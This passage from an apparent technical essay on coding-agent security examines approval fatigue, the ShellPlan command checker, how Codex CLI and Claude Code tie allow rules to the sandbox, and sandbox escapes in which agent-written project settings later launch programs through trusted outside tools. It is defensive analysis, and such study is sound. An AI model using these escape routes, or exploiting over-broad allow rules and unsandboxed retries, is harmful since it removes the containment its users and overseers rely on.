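where C is the number of reviews the person can handle before tiring. With C set to 25, escalating 64 percent of the actions let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57 percent through. The result follows from the assumed formula, and Turan chose mostly hard cases. The decline among Anthropic's testers supports the direction of the assumption. But the formula starts with a perfect reviewer, and those testers missed more than four fifths of the dangerous commands even when fresh.

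Approval prompts might work better if they showed what a command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 31 of them the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the files. A typed plan contains some of that information, but ShellPlan has no plan to display for the many lines it escalates because it can't compile them. If a person approves one of these lines and an ordinary shell then runs it, the shell's second reading of the command returns. This didn't happen in Li's benchmark, because nobody could approve anything.

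Returning a refusal to the agent first, as Sapien does, seems better than prompting a person straight away. Two thirds of the harmless tasks that ShellPlan interrupted still finished without human help. Supporting more of the syntax that agents commonly use would reduce refusals without loosening the rules.

People are also more likely to switch off a gate that interrupts them too often. According to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and many of those rules covered a whole programming language's interpreter. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure instead of trust, so they are a poor reason to grant permanent permission.

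### Keeping the sandbox independent of approval

A sandbox is most valuable when the approval check has made a mistake. Let S be the set of effects that the sandbox permits. If the sandbox stays on, an admitted command can have only the effects in

E(s, σ) ∩ S

If approval turns the sandbox off, as it does under Codex CLI's allow rules, the sandbox restrains only the commands that the checker didn't approve. A single over-allow then removes both protections, and the command can have every effect in E(s, σ).

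Claude Code also links allow rules to the sandbox, but more weakly than Codex does. An allow rule doesn't turn off the sandbox for a command's first attempt. But if the command fails there and Claude retries it outside the sandbox, a matching allow rule also approves the retry, according to Anthropic's documentation, and the user gets no prompt. Users and administrators can disable these retries.

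When a legitimate command can't work inside the sandbox, widening the sandbox slightly is usually safer than removing it. Anthropic recommends granting access to a particular folder rather than excluding a program from the sandbox. In auto mode, Claude can list the network hosts that a command needs, and a classifier reviews them with the command. If the classifier approves, the sandbox opens those hosts only to that command and only while it runs. A wrong approval can expose a host, but the sandbox's other limits still apply.

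ShellPlan's design keeps the two layers separate, but Li didn't combine them when testing it in a real product. Li routed Codex CLI's shell commands through ShellPlan, which stopped all five attacks that had succeeded against the standard product in read-only mode. ShellPlan's processes ran outside Codex's sandbox, under a low-privilege account. The test therefore shows that ShellPlan can work with an existing agent, but not how well it works with that agent's sandbox.

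### Programs outside that read the agent's files

An agent's sandbox doesn't limit the developer's editor, version-control extension or build tool, which run outside it and read the same project folder. Many project files contain settings that determine which programs these tools start. An agent that may write to the project can change such a file without exceeding any limit, and a trusted tool may later act on the change with the developer's full access. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that almost all the boundary failures found in four coding products depended on a trusted component outside the sandbox.

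In the agreement condition, E(s, σ) would have to include whatever other programs later do with the files the agent writes. A checker can't determine this when the agent writes them, and ShellPlan's second guarantee covers only the processes that a plan starts.

One defence is to protect the files most likely to start programs. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to its own settings, shell startup files, some editor settings and parts of Git's records, even in folders where the user has allowed writing. This is a denylist, so it can miss the settings file of a less familiar tool. Cohen and colleagues, whose employer sells security software for this problem, recommend running helper programs under the same policy as the agent where possible.

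Even then, the agent's normal output is code that someone will eventually run. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* warns that the agent can still modify the project's code under any form of isolation that leaves the project folder writable. Developers therefore need to review those changes before running the code outside the sandbox, or run it in a separate sandbox.
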